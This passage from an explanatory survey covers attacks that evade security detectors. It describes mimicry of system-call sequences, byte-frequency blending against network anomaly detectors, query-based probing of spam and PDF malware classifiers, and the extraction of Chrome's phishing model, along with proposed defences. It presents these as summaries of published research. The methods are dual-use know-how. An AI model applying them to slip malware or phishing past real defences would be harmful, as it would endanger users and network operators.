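The attacker can pad a series of system calls much as the scammer pads a message. If he makes a call with an invalid argument, the call fails and does nothing, but pH records its name as if it had succeeded. Wagner and Soto found that almost every system call could serve as padding this way. One exception is the call that ends the program.

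For example, suppose a detector stores pairs of calls instead of runs of six, and the pairs include "open, read" and "read, write" but not "open, write". An attack that opens a file and then writes to it would raise an alarm. If the attacker inserts a read that does nothing between the two calls, the sequence becomes "open, read, write", and the detector raises no alarm because both pairs are stored.

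Finding suitable padding by hand would be slow because the runs are six calls long and there are many possible calls, so Wagner and Soto automated the search. They described the detector as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads its input. Each state stands for the last five calls. If the next call completes a run that pH has learned, the machine moves to the state for the five most recent calls. Otherwise it moves to an alarm state and stays there. The set A of accepted inputs contains every sequence that never reaches the alarm state.

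They wrote a second automaton for M, the variants of the attack. If the attack consists of the calls a, b and c, and N is the set of calls that can serve as padding, the variants have the form

N\* a N\* b N\* c N\*

where N\* means any number of padding calls, including none. A program then combined the two automata and searched for a sequence that both accept. The combined machine had only some tens of thousands of states, and the search took less than a second.

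Wagner and Soto's first search found no version of the attack that pH would accept. The script made 15 system calls, which they reduced to seven by merging nine repetitions of one call. Three of the seven never appeared in any sequence that pH accepted, so padding the attack with other calls could not hide them.

Wagner and Soto then changed the attack so that it didn't need the three calls. One call created a directory, but an existing directory would work as well. The other two only gave the attacker an interactive command line, so they changed the attack's goal to adding an administrator account to the password file, which doesn't require one. After a few hours of interactive work with the search program, they found a sequence that caused no mismatches. It has well over a hundred calls, of which only eight carry out the attack. Making pH's alarm threshold stricter would not detect it,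 because there are no mismatches.

The first search correctly found that A ∩ M was empty for that attack. However, a proof of immunity covers only the goals that someone thought to include in M, and an attacker who learns which calls the detector would notice can choose a different goal.

Wagner and Soto never turned the sequence into a working exploit or ran it on a machine that pH protected. They checked it against the learned database using stide, a related detector stricter than pH, which accepted it. They also tested only one script, one server program, one system configuration and one detector. A newer version of pH used runs of nine calls, which might have made the search harder, but they didn't test it.

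### Arguments, return addresses and the reply to them

Wagner and Soto suggested that detectors should also examine the arguments of system calls and record which calls fail. In *Anomalous System Call Detection*, Mutz, Valeur and colleagues built a detector that examines arguments and ignores the order of calls. For each system call, it learns features such as the usual length, characters and structure of the arguments. On a standard set of test data from 1999, it found all 25 attacks on four programs and raised 39 false alarms. A detector that checked sequences of calls missed three of the attacks and raised 208 false alarms.

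Mutz and colleagues also ran an exploit against wuftpd, and their detector flagged 86 system calls. They argue that padding would not have hidden any of them, since the detector judges each call separately. That is true, but 84 of the 86 were attempts to start another program with one of the three calls that Wagner and Soto had dropped. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the detector would catch Wagner and Soto's final sequence.

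It might still catch the sequence because padding calls often have very odd arguments, as Inoue and Somayaji (2006) point out in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*. They say an earlier detector from Mutz's group could detect Wagner and Soto's attack. Mutz and colleagues tested their detector only on the undisguised exploit, and they say it is not immune to an attacker who also imitates normal arguments.

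Other designers recorded where in the program each system call came from. When one function calls another, the program stores a return address, the place to resume when the second function finishes. These addresses are part of the call stack, and together they show the chain of functions that led to a system call. An attacker's injected code doesn't belong to any legitimate chain.

Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, trained detectors on four server programs and searched exhaustively for the shortest undetected way to add an account to the password file. On one version of the Apache web server, the attack needed 28 system calls to evade a detector that checked return addresses and tracked one previous call. When the detector tracked two or more previous calls, no undetected version of the attack existed. Checking the addresses added about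 6% to the running time of a test job.

Gao and colleagues then showed that an attacker can forge the addresses. They wrote a small vulnerable program and an attack that evaded the first detector to check full call stacks by putting false entries on the program's stack. Their search had already assumed that forgery was possible, so the Apache result is still valid. However, that result applies to only one fixed series of calls, and Wagner and Soto's first search had also found nothing.

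*Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* (Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, 2005) showed how an attacker can make several system calls despite stack checking. After the attacker forges the stack and makes one call, control returns to the original program. This had seemed to be another advantage of stack checking, since most attacks need several calls. But before giving up control, the attacker can change data in the program's memory so that the program later jumps back to his code. He can repeat this for each call, and then, as with pH, he has to find an acceptable order of calls.

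Their tool finds suitable changes automatically using symbolic execution, which works through a program with unknowns in place of actual values, then solves for the values that would lead to a chosen point. The researchers used the tool to exploit three small sample programs without triggering either of two detectors that checked where calls came from.

They also analysed three real programs but did not attack them. From 100 random starting points in each, the tool found a way to regain control from 83 in the Apache web server, 93 in an FTP server and 88 in a mail server. Most successes required changing only one memory location. In 30 of the 36 failures, the tool reached the end of the function it had started in and could not determine where the program would go next, which a real attacker could usually find out. *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks*,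 a later paper by Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi, proposed a defence based on a map of the paths a program can take.

Somayaji, who helped design pH, and Inoue think this contest led detector design in the wrong direction. Each added feature makes mimicry harder but also makes more legitimate behaviour look new, so the detector needs more training or raises more false alarms. Some designers avoided false alarms by working out from a program's code everything it could legitimately do. Their detectors cannot catch an attacker who abuses one of those legitimate abilities. For example, in one old attack on the mail program sendmail, the attacker planted a link in a temporary folder, and sendmail, running only its own code, followed the link and overwrote a file of his choice.

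They add that mimicry would have been a realistic option for only one of the exploits in Forrest's original tests. This is a good reason not to judge a detector by its resistance to mimicry alone, but it is weaker evidence that mimicry is rare, because whoever wrote those exploits had no such detector to evade. Inoue and Somayaji recommend combining several simple detectors that observe different things, and Mutz and colleagues suggest adding a sequence detector to theirs. An attacker would then need one set of calls that gets past all the detectors.

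### Matching the statistics of network traffic

A detector called PAYL records how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in normal network packets of each length, then scores new packets by how far they depart from that profile. This worked well against polymorphic attacks, which encrypt themselves differently each time so that no fixed signature matches. PAYL could still detect them because every copy contains many byte values that are rare in web traffic, which is mostly printable text.

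In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), Fogla, Sharif and colleagues designed attacks that also match the profile. They assume the attacker already controls a machine that exchanges normal traffic with the target, so he can observe that traffic and approximate PAYL's profile. He replaces each byte value in his code with one that is common in normal packets, pairing the most frequent values in his code with the most frequent in those packets. He then fills the rest of the packet with bytes that bring the frequencies closer to the profile. A short decoding routine sent with the attack restores the original code at the target.

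The researchers collected 15 days of web traffic to their university department. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, about 4.4 million packets, and gave the attacker only the last day. They tested two versions of PAYL, one that counted single bytes and one that counted pairs of adjacent bytes, which captures a little of their order. For comparison, they used CLET, an existing tool that pads attacks but doesn't substitute bytes, and set PAYL's thresholds so that it caught every CLET attack.

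The blended attacks scored well below those thresholds for all three packet lengths in the test. The attacker's profile settled after only 8 to 40 packets of normal traffic, depending on the packet length and the version of PAYL.

Fogla and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds. Even when PAYL flagged 10% of normal packets, an attack spread over three packets of the longest size, 1,460 bytes, evaded the version that counted single bytes. Two packets were enough against the version that counted pairs. Attacks were harder to disguise in short packets, which left less room for padding. At the same false positive rate, the attacker needed 17 packets of 418 bytes to evade the single-byte version, and one of the two substitution methods failed. Most of the attacks still worked under the stricter thresholds but had to be longer, and no network operator could tolerate a detector that flags a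 tenth of normal traffic.

Counting pairs helped only slightly. It raised the scores of the attacks, but also those of unusual legitimate packets, so it needed a higher threshold to keep false positives down.

In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) proved that finding the best possible blend is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This doesn't guarantee the defender's safety, because the attacker only needs a blend that scores below the threshold. Fogla and Lee showed that the attacker can translate the task into a standard form and use existing solvers to find a nearly optimal blend.

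To counter these attacks, Fogla and colleagues suggest counting pairs of bytes a certain distance apart and choosing that distance at random during training. The attacker would have to guess the distance before blending, and if several detectors used different distances, the attack would have to satisfy all of them at once. Each detector would still be deterministic after training. The added protection would depend on keeping the distances secret, so it would last only until someone leaked them or an attacker worked them out by testing packets. The researchers had only preliminary results for this idea. They also expect that some detectors that look for executable code in traffic, instead of counting bytes, could catch their attacks, though these detectors usually need more computation.

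### Starting from something normal

An attacker can also start with normal activity and change as little of it as possible, rather than adding normal features to an attack. Kruegel and colleagues describe doing this inside a running program. The attacker alters a variable that the program will later use in a system call, such as the name of a file to open, and lets the program continue. The program then makes the call itself, in the usual order and from the usual place, with genuine return addresses. Only the argument is wrong, and a detector that checks arguments will miss it if the new value resembles the normal ones.

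In 2013, Maiorca and colleagues described a way to evade PDF malware detectors, which they called reverse mimicry. The attacker inserts malicious content into a harmless document. Some PDF detectors base their decision on a file's structure, meaning the kinds of objects it contains and how they connect. If the original document is large and the insertion is small, most of what such a detector measures still comes from the harmless document.

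This method requires less knowledge of the detector than padding does. The scammer who added "thanks" and "meeting" had to guess that those words would count in his favour. If he instead copies a real supplier's note thanking the accountant for a meeting and inserts his urgent invoice and link, the message scores the same 3.5, and he doesn't need to know any of the weights. The message must still contain the malicious content, so a detector that extracts that content and judges it separately would remove most of this advantage.

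## Learning where the detector draws the line by querying it

Until now the scammer has had to guess which words count against him. If he can open a mailbox behind the same filter and send test messages to it, he can find out. He takes the message that scores 6.5 and removes one feature at a time. The filter blocks the message without "urgent" (4.5) and without the link (5.0), but delivers it without "invoice" (3.5). He can't see the scores, but after these three queries he knows that "invoice" weighs more than either of the other two features, because only removing it took the message below the threshold.

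Words that lower the score are harder to find from the original message. Adding "thanks" lowers its score to 4.5 and adding "meeting" lowers it to 5.5, but the filter still blocks both versions. The version without "urgent" is only half a point above the threshold, so adding either word gets it through. An attacker who receives only yes/no answers therefore first tries to find an input close to the threshold, where a small change in score can change the answer.

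If the provider included the score in each message's headers, he could skip that step. Each of his first three tests would have given him an exact weight, such as 6.5 − 4.5 = 2.0 for "urgent". If the filter ran on his own computer, he could test as many messages as he liked without anyone noticing and might be able to read the weights directly.

### How many queries an attacker needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, the theoretical companion to their work on good words, treated probing as a problem of cost. The attacker has an ideal input, such as the message that makes the best sales pitch, and every change makes it less useful to him. If xᵃ is the ideal input and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, an altered input x costs

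a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The attacker wants the lowest-cost input that the detector labels benign. He starts with one input that the detector blocks and one that it accepts. He can submit any others, but he learns only their labels. Lowd and Meek consider a type of detector easy to evade if he can always find a benign-labeled input whose cost is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible, using a number of queries that grows only as a polynomial in the number of features (and in the length of the numbers involved). Trying every combination of n yes/no features doesn't meet this condition, because it would take 2ⁿ queries.

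Suppose the detector compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and the attacker can adjust each feature by any amount. He changes the blocked input into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature he changed must have some weight. He repeatedly halves the range of values in which that feature flips the label, until he has an input almost exactly on the threshold. He then moves a known distance away from the threshold and measures how far he has to change each of the other features to cross it again. A feature that needs half as much change has twice the weight. Each unit of change to a feature also carries some penalty for the attacker, so he returns to the blocked input and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of penalty. Lowd and Meek proved that this brings his total penalty as close to the minimum as he likes.

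The problem is harder when features are only present or absent, like those of the mail filter. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. But Lowd and Meek proved that if every change to the attacker's ideal message counts equally, he can find an accepted input with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts from a known accepted input and undoes each of its differences from the ideal message if the detector still accepts the result. He also tries to replace any two remaining differences with a single new one, and stops when neither step works.

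The scammer could start from a harmless note that contains "thanks" and "meeting" and none of the three suspicious features. It differs from his ideal message in five ways and scores −3.0. He adds "urgent" (−1.0), then the link (0.5), then "invoice" (3.5), and each version arrives. Removing "thanks" raises the score to 5.5, and removing "meeting" raises it to 4.5. The filter blocks both attempts, so he keeps the two words. He then tries removing both words along with one of the suspicious features, and the message arrives when that feature is "invoice". After at most eight queries, he has his ideal message with only "invoice" missing.

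Some detectors resist this kind of search. If a detector accepts only two inputs and the attacker knows the one that suits him less, he can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible input. But a detector that strict would be useless for filtering mail, and the detectors people use have to accept many different inputs.

Lowd and Meek also tested the method on the two Hotmail spam filters from their good-word study. The simulated attacker started from one spam message and one legitimate message, and could add or remove only words from a limited list. They ran the search 1,000 times for each filter and list:

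| Words the attacker could change | Naive Bayes: median words changed | Naive Bayes: median queries | Maximum entropy: median words changed | Maximum entropy: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| The 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 12 | 9,000 |

More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible, and the worst needed 50% more. The table leaves out the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the label (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy). The attack's weak point is the number of queries it needs. A provider would probably notice 9,000 nearly identical test messages, let alone 261,000. But Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they say that an attacker who knows something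 about spam can succeed with far fewer queries.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory beyond detectors that add up weights. Their results cover every detector for which either the blocked inputs or the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. This includes anomaly detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of a typical input. For some of these detectors, the number of queries needed to map the whole boundary grows exponentially with the number of features. But an attacker only needs to find one accepted input that differs little from the attack they want to send.

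If the set of inputs the detector blocks is convex, an attacker can estimate the smallest change that would get his input accepted. He picks a size C and tests every input he can reach by changing one feature by C, in either direction. With 100 features, that makes 200 tests. If the detector accepts one of these inputs, a total change of C is enough. If it blocks them all, it must also block everything between them, which includes every input within a total change of C, so the smallest change that works is larger than C. Either result narrows the range of possible sizes, and he repeats the test with a size inside the new range. If he knows at first only that the smallest change lies in a range whose top is 1,000 times its bottom, seven rounds, or at most 1,400 queries, bring him within 10% of it.

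Both papers assume that the attacker knows which features the detector measures and can produce an input with any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. A malicious file with an arbitrary set of features may not open. The theory also includes no check that the disguised input still works, except for what the attacker builds into his cost function.

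### Evolving malicious PDFs against a score

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, worked with real files and ran them to check whether they were still malicious. Their system, EvadeML, submits files to the detector and reads the scores it returns. Using it requires a rough idea of what kind of feature the detector uses, but no knowledge of the detector's internal workings.

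Xu and colleagues chose two detectors of malicious PDFs. PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that each vote on the file, and its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Its features include the counts, sizes and positions of objects in the file, as well as metadata such as the author and creation date. They attacked a published re-implementation that used 135 of PDFrate's 202 features and performed almost as well as the original. Hidost is a support vector machine with a curved boundary between malicious and benign files. A PDF is organised as a tree of objects, and Hidost checks which of 6,087 common paths through that tree are present.

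Hidost's designers had built it to resist evasion. In their own test it missed 28 of 5,000 malicious files without an attack and 30 under what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack". They suggested that an attacker can control the document's structure but has only limited control over what the classifier measures, because a complicated mathematical transformation separates the two.

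EvadeML uses genetic programming, a trial-and-error search modelled on evolution. It makes 48 copies of a malicious PDF and randomly deletes, inserts or replaces objects in each, taking the new objects from three harmless PDFs. The detector scores how malicious each copy looks, and a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, opens the copy in an old version of Adobe's PDF reader. If a copy no longer makes the same network requests as the original, EvadeML treats it as broken and replaces it with the original or one of the better copies. It then alters the working copies with the lowest scores and repeats the process for up to 20 generations. When a series of changes evades the detector or comes close, EvadeML saves it and tries it on other files.

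The sandbox check makes the results much more convincing, because Xu and colleagues also tried a tool that looks for malicious code without running the file in a real reader, and it accepted many variants that would not have worked. But the check restricted the sample. Of 10,980 malicious PDFs in a public archive, only 1,384 distinct files showed network activity in the sandbox and survived the rewriting that the experiment required. Before any attack, PDFrate detected 1,378 of these and Hidost only 502. Hidost therefore missed almost two thirds of the files, compared with 28 in 5,000 in its designers' test. The rewriting may have contributed to this gap, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about relying on a detection rate from one test set.

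The experiment used the 500 files that both detectors caught. For each file, EvadeML found a working variant that PDFrate labelled benign, and it did the same for Hidost. On one desktop computer, evading PDFrate took just under six days, or 16 minutes per file, and evading Hidost took about two days, or five minutes per file. The sandbox took most of that time, and more machines would have shortened it.

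Many of the changes were trivial. Inserting a single page from a harmless document got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. In another case, adding several pages lowered a file's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5, mainly by raising the number of fonts from 0 to 70. Malware authors rarely put text in their files, so PDFrate had learned to treat a file without fonts as suspicious. That pattern held in the training data, but the attack still works when the file contains fonts.

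Hidost's designers had concentrated on attackers who add material to a file, because they expected that removing objects would stop the attack from working. Most of EvadeML's variants removed something, but 761 of the 2,859 that evaded Hidost only added features, the kind of attack Hidost had seemed to withstand. In the earlier test, the designers' own method of adding features had failed, but a random search later found additions that worked.

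Xu and colleagues also tested each detector on the variants that had evaded the other. Variants that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, even though EvadeML had made them without querying PDFrate. Variants that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files. Evading Hidost involves rearranging the file's structure, which also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate measures. The changes that evade PDFrate mostly don't change the paths that Hidost uses. An attacker can therefore sometimes practise on a detector he owns and then evade one he has never queried, but this depends heavily on the pair of detectors.

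The files exploited two old flaws in Adobe's reader. Neither detector changed during the attack, and the researchers had unlimited access to the scores. They suggested that hiding the scores might make their search infeasible, but doubted it would stop an attacker who could practise on a similar detector.

### Evasion with only yes or no

In 2017, Dang, Huang and Chang tested that suggestion in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*. They used the same 500 files, retrained versions of the same two detectors, and the same kinds of random change, but the detectors returned only "accept" or "reject". Their program, EvadeHC, has to identify which rejected file is closest to being accepted, and a rejection alone doesn't reveal that.

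EvadeHC measures how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. It makes random changes to a file until the file has stopped working and the detector has started accepting it. The attack succeeds if the detector accepts the file while it still works. If a file stops working after 42 changes and the detector accepts it only after 60, the attack has failed by a gap of 18 changes. A sequence that breaks the file after 45 changes and gets it accepted after 50 is more promising, because the gap is only 5. EvadeHC runs 20 sequences and keeps the five with the smallest gaps. It then goes three quarters of the way to the point where each file broke and starts new sequences from there.

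EvadeHC uses binary search to find the points where the detector's answers change. It tests the middle of a sequence, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This works only if the answers are reliable, and Dang and colleagues assume the detector is deterministic.

EvadeHC evaded both PDFrate and Hidost with all 500 files. Against PDFrate, most files took at most 494 detector queries on average, and the hardest took 786. Unguided random changes also succeeded eventually. On a cluster of ten machines, they took an average of 6.7 hours to find a variant that evaded Hidost, while EvadeHC took five minutes.

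Dang and colleagues then made both detectors stricter by lowering their thresholds, and limited the attacker to 2,500 queries per file. For comparison they ran the method of Xu and colleagues, which still saw the scores, under the same limit. The table gives the share of files that evaded detection:

| Detector and threshold | EvadeHC (yes/no answers) | Method of Xu and colleagues (scores) |
|---|---|---|
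| PDFrate, 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| PDFrate, 0.40 | 67% | 52% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 35% | 26% |
| Hidost, −0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| Hidost, −0.50 | 86% | 72% |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 62% | 50% |

Surprisingly, the attacker with less information did better. Dang and colleagues point out that EvadeHC also uses the sandbox to measure how close each file is to breaking, whereas the other method uses it only to discard files that have already broken. They also stopped that method from reusing successful changes from one file on the next, so the comparison applies to an attacker with a single file to disguise. Even so, hiding the scores did not protect these detectors.

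The table also shows that lowering PDFrate's threshold from 0.45 to 0.35 protected about two thirds of the files from an attacker with 2,500 queries. PDFrate's designers had reported that thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 made little difference to its accuracy on ordinary files, because most of them score close to 0 or 1. If that is right, the lower threshold would add few false positives, but Dang and colleagues did not measure the false positive rate.

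Another suggested defence is to look for the probing itself. A detector that stored recent submissions could recognise when hundreds of them were variations on one file. This would not help if the attacker had a copy of the detector to practise on.

### Detectors in use

Google's Chrome browser has included such a copy for every user, a classifier built to warn people about phishing pages too new for Google's blacklists. In 2016, when Chrome had more than a billion users, Liang, Su and colleagues extracted the classifier from Chromium, the browser's open-source version, for their paper *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*.

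The classifier turned out to work much like the mail filter. It had 2,130 weighted rules, most of which used one to four features, such as a word on the page or part of the web address. It added the weights of the matching rules to get a total z, converted z to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ), and treated the page as suspicious if the score was at least 0.5.

Google had tried to hide the features by storing them as hashes. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the text. But it is deterministic, so the same text always produces the same string. The researchers hashed large collections of words and web addresses and looked for matches among the stored hashes, probing the hash function instead of the classifier. They recovered every feature in 1,807 of the rules (84.8%) and at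 least one feature in another 196.

They then collected 100 recent phishing pages and either added features with negative weights or removed features with positive weights. Either change got all 100 pages past the classifier. Adding six terms to one imitation of a bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. Such text can be the same colour as the background, so that visitors don't see it. Chrome requested a further check from Google's servers only if the score reached 0.5, so the altered pages also avoided the servers' more thorough analysis.

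Liang and colleagues considered keeping the source code closed and obfuscating it, but concluded that both would only slow an attacker down, because the classifier still has to run on a machine the attacker controls. Google later replaced the features that Liang's team had exposed with a neural network that examines an image of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) evaluated the newer detector in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* and reported that altered pages could bypass the image classifier completely while still looking convincing to people.

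Proofpoint Email Protection ran on servers that attackers couldn't access, but versions up to September 2019 wrote the filter's scores into message headers, according to the public vulnerability record CVE-2019-20634. Anyone who collected enough messages with these headers could train a copycat model, then test emails on the copy alone until they found ones that would score well.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, explain why attackers can often copy a detector. A defender can build a detector only if some efficient method can learn it from labelled examples. Once the detector is running, its answers are also labelled examples, and they are easier to learn from than the originals because at least one classifier of that type, the detector itself, fits them perfectly. The attacker can therefore build a copy using the defender's own method.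 When Vorobeychik and Li tested this on a public collection of emails, copies of a support vector machine were more accurate than copies of a naive Bayes filter. They attribute the difference to the support vector machine being the better learning method, which helps the attacker as well as the defender.

Their proof guarantees that the copy agrees with the original on typical inputs. Disguised attacks are not typical, so the copy may misclassify them. The attacker would need to test his best candidates on the real detector, but this takes a few queries instead of thousands.

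### Whether determinism helps the attacker

All of these searches rely on the detector always giving the same answer to the same input. Nelson and colleagues state this determinism as an assumption, as do Dang and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek leave detectors with noisy answers as an open question. If the scammer's message without "invoice" arrives in his own mailbox, it will also arrive in the accountant's, provided both mailboxes use the same version of the filter with the same settings. In Chrome, a page that passed on the attacker's computer would pass on every computer with that version of the classifier.

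A defender can make the filter's answers unpredictable, but the scammer can mostly undo this by repeating his queries. Suppose the filter deliberately gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently for each query. If the scammer sends the same message nine times and goes by the majority, he gets the right answer about 98% of the time, because five or more of the nine answers are wrong only about 2% of the time. An attack that took 494 queries would then take nine times as many, or about 4,400. That might matter if the provider limits or monitors queries, but it wouldn't matter if the scammer had an offline copy of the filter.

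Random answers would do much more harm to the filter's owner. Such a filter would block a fifth of the legitimate mail it should accept. It would also let through a fifth of the scams it recognises, so the scammer could send the original message five times instead of disguising it. Dang and colleagues propose, but did not test, a milder version in which the detector randomises its answers only for inputs that score close to the threshold. Few ordinary inputs score there, so few customers would notice. This would disrupt searches that depend on finding the threshold, but the scammer could respond by aiming for a lower score. Removing "invoice" and adding "thanks" lowers his message's score to 1.5, well away from any noise around 4.0.

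A defender can also train several different classifiers and choose one at random for each input. Vorobeychik and Li analysed this for two classifiers. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which they disagree, and let p be the probability of using the first one. The attacker's best copy will then be wrong about a share of inputs equal to

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

The error in the attacker's copy is largest when the defender chooses between the two classifiers by tossing a fair coin. But two accurate classifiers can't disagree often, since at least one of them is wrong whenever they do. If each is wrong on about 3% of inputs, they disagree on at most 6% (Δ), and the attacker's copy is wrong at most 3% of the time. In experiments with pairs of spam filters, randomisation made copying less accurate, but this effect shrank as the defender trained on more data and the two filters became more alike.

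They then modelled attacks. A targeted attacker looks for one input that gets past one of the two classifiers. He succeeds if the defender uses that classifier, and he may succeed even if the defender uses the other. In this model the coin toss is always the defender's best choice, and it reduces the attacker's chance of success to 1 − Δ/2. When Δ is 6%, his chance is still 97%. The formula implies that less accurate classifiers give better protection, because they disagree more, but Vorobeychik and Li warn against taking this as advice. An attacker who can find an input that fools both classifiers succeeds every time.

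They found that against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs, the defender should usually just use the more accurate classifier. Randomisation is therefore most useful against targeted attacks, where its benefit depends on the classifiers being accurate but making different mistakes. It can work even if the attacker knows both classifiers, because he still doesn't know which one will judge his next message.

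Theoretical results on randomisation in general appear to conflict. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization Matters*, proved that under mild conditions, for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one does better when the attacker is penalised for altering inputs. Gnecco-Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, dropped the penalty and proved that for any randomised classifier with two labels, some deterministic one does at least as well.

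The second result follows from a short argument. Suppose a randomised filter blocks each message with a probability that depends on its content. It can do this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each message and blocking the message if its probability is higher than that number. Using the same fixed number for every message makes the filter deterministic. Even if the attacker always finds the disguise with the lowest chance of being blocked, the randomised filter's error rate is the average of the error rates of all these fixed filters, so at least one of them must do as well as the randomised filter. But the argument assumes the attacker already knows the probabilities. It doesn't count the queries needed to learn them, and increasing that number is the main practical reason to add randomness.

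Randomness would also make the filter harder to audit and retest than a deterministic one, because the same message could get different verdicts. After the owner changes the weights to stop a scam that a customer reported, a randomised filter might block the message on the first test and still let it through one time in ten. The owner would have to see it blocked 29 times in a row to rule out a miss rate that high with 95% confidence, and repeat this for every message in the test set.

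An owner who runs the detector on a server can keep these benefits and still make probing harder, because the owner can restrict outsiders' access without restricting its own tests. The server can keep its scores private, limit how many messages a new account can send through the filter, and watch for long runs of similar messages. EvadeHC shows that keeping scores private is not enough on its own, but its 494 queries are easier to notice than a single query. Google could not restrict queries to a classifier it had installed in every copy of Chrome.

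## How different classifier types compare under attack

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can calculate the best disguise without sending test messages. Researchers compare types of classifier against this full-knowledge attacker so that none looks strong merely because its details are secret. In several studies, older and simpler models were easier to fool than neural networks, although part of the gap reflects how well each attack suited each model. Published results therefore don't support the idea that a detector is harder to fool because it doesn't use a neural network.

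### The distance to a straight boundary

For a detector that adds up weights, the smallest change has an exact formula. Let w be the list of weights and x the list of feature values, and let b be a constant chosen so that the detector blocks an input if w·x + b is zero or more. In the mail filter, b is −4.0. The quickest way to lower the score is to change every feature in proportion to its weight. Each unit of distance in that direction lowers the score by ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so the distance to the boundary is

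|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The scammer's original message scores 6.5, which is 2.5 above the threshold. The squared weights add up to 20.25, so ‖w‖ is 4.5 and the distance is 2.5 / 4.5, or about 0.56. To cover exactly that distance, he would have to remove 37% of the word "invoice", add a quarter of the word "thanks", and make similar fractional changes to the other three features.

An attacker can't change a word feature by a fraction, because a word is either in the message or not. He cares about how many features he has to change, which is one if he can remove "invoice" and two if he can only add words. The size of the smallest change that evades the classifier therefore depends on how the researcher measures change, and a model can be robust by one measure but fragile by another.

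### Following the slope of a curved boundary

Some support vector machines draw a curved boundary using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The score is

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

where each xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is +1 if it is malicious and −1 if it is benign, and αᵢ is a weight set in training. A common kernel is k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 if the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. An input gets a high score if it is close to malicious examples and far from benign ones.

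No simple formula gives the distance to such a boundary, but an attacker who knows the model can use gradient descent. He computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. This can stall far from all the training examples, where every kernel value is close to 0 and the score hardly changes in any direction.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, dealt with this by adding a term that pulls the input towards known benign examples. Their attack minimises

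g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

where the sum covers n benign examples, λ sets the strength of the pull and h sets how far it reaches. They also limit how much the input may change in total.

The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs, split randomly into equal training and test sets, with results averaged over five splits. The features were the counts of about 100 keywords that describe a PDF's contents. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, up to 50. Each detector had a false positive rate of 0.5%.

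The attack got almost every malicious file past the linear support vector machine by adding 5 to 10 keywords, in most cases the same keyword repeatedly. The support vector machine with a curved boundary took more added keywords to evade. Neural networks with a single hidden layer seemed much more robust than either, but only when the attack didn't pull files towards benign examples. Without that pull, the search for many files began on a flat part of the network's score and made no progress. The attack succeeded far more often once the pull was added, so the networks' apparent robustness was partly the result of a poor search.

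Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the features and the type of model but not its settings. This attacker trained a copy of the model on 100 files labelled by the target classifier. Without the pull toward benign files, the resulting attacks worked only slightly less often than those of the attacker who knew everything. In both cases the researchers changed keyword counts instead of actual PDFs, though they argue that producing matching files would be straightforward.

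### Trees have no slope to follow

Each tree in a tree ensemble is a series of yes/no questions about an input, such as whether a file has more than ten fonts. The answers lead to an end point, called a leaf, that holds a number, and the ensemble's score is the sum of these numbers across all the trees. The score therefore changes in jumps and is flat between them, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

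Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the attack into an integer program instead. This is a set of equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard software can search for the best solution. Each question has an unknown that is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Each leaf has an unknown lᵢ that is 1 if the tree ends there. The answers must be consistent, so a file can't have fewer than five fonts in one tree and more than ten in another. Exactly one leaf per tree must be active, and it must be the one that the answers lead to. Finally, if vᵢ is the number stored in leaf i, a malicious input gets a benign label when

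Σ vᵢ lᵢ < 0

The solver looks for the solution closest to the original input, so when it finishes, no smaller change would work. This problem is NP-complete in the worst case, but the solver could handle the ordinary tree ensembles in the study.

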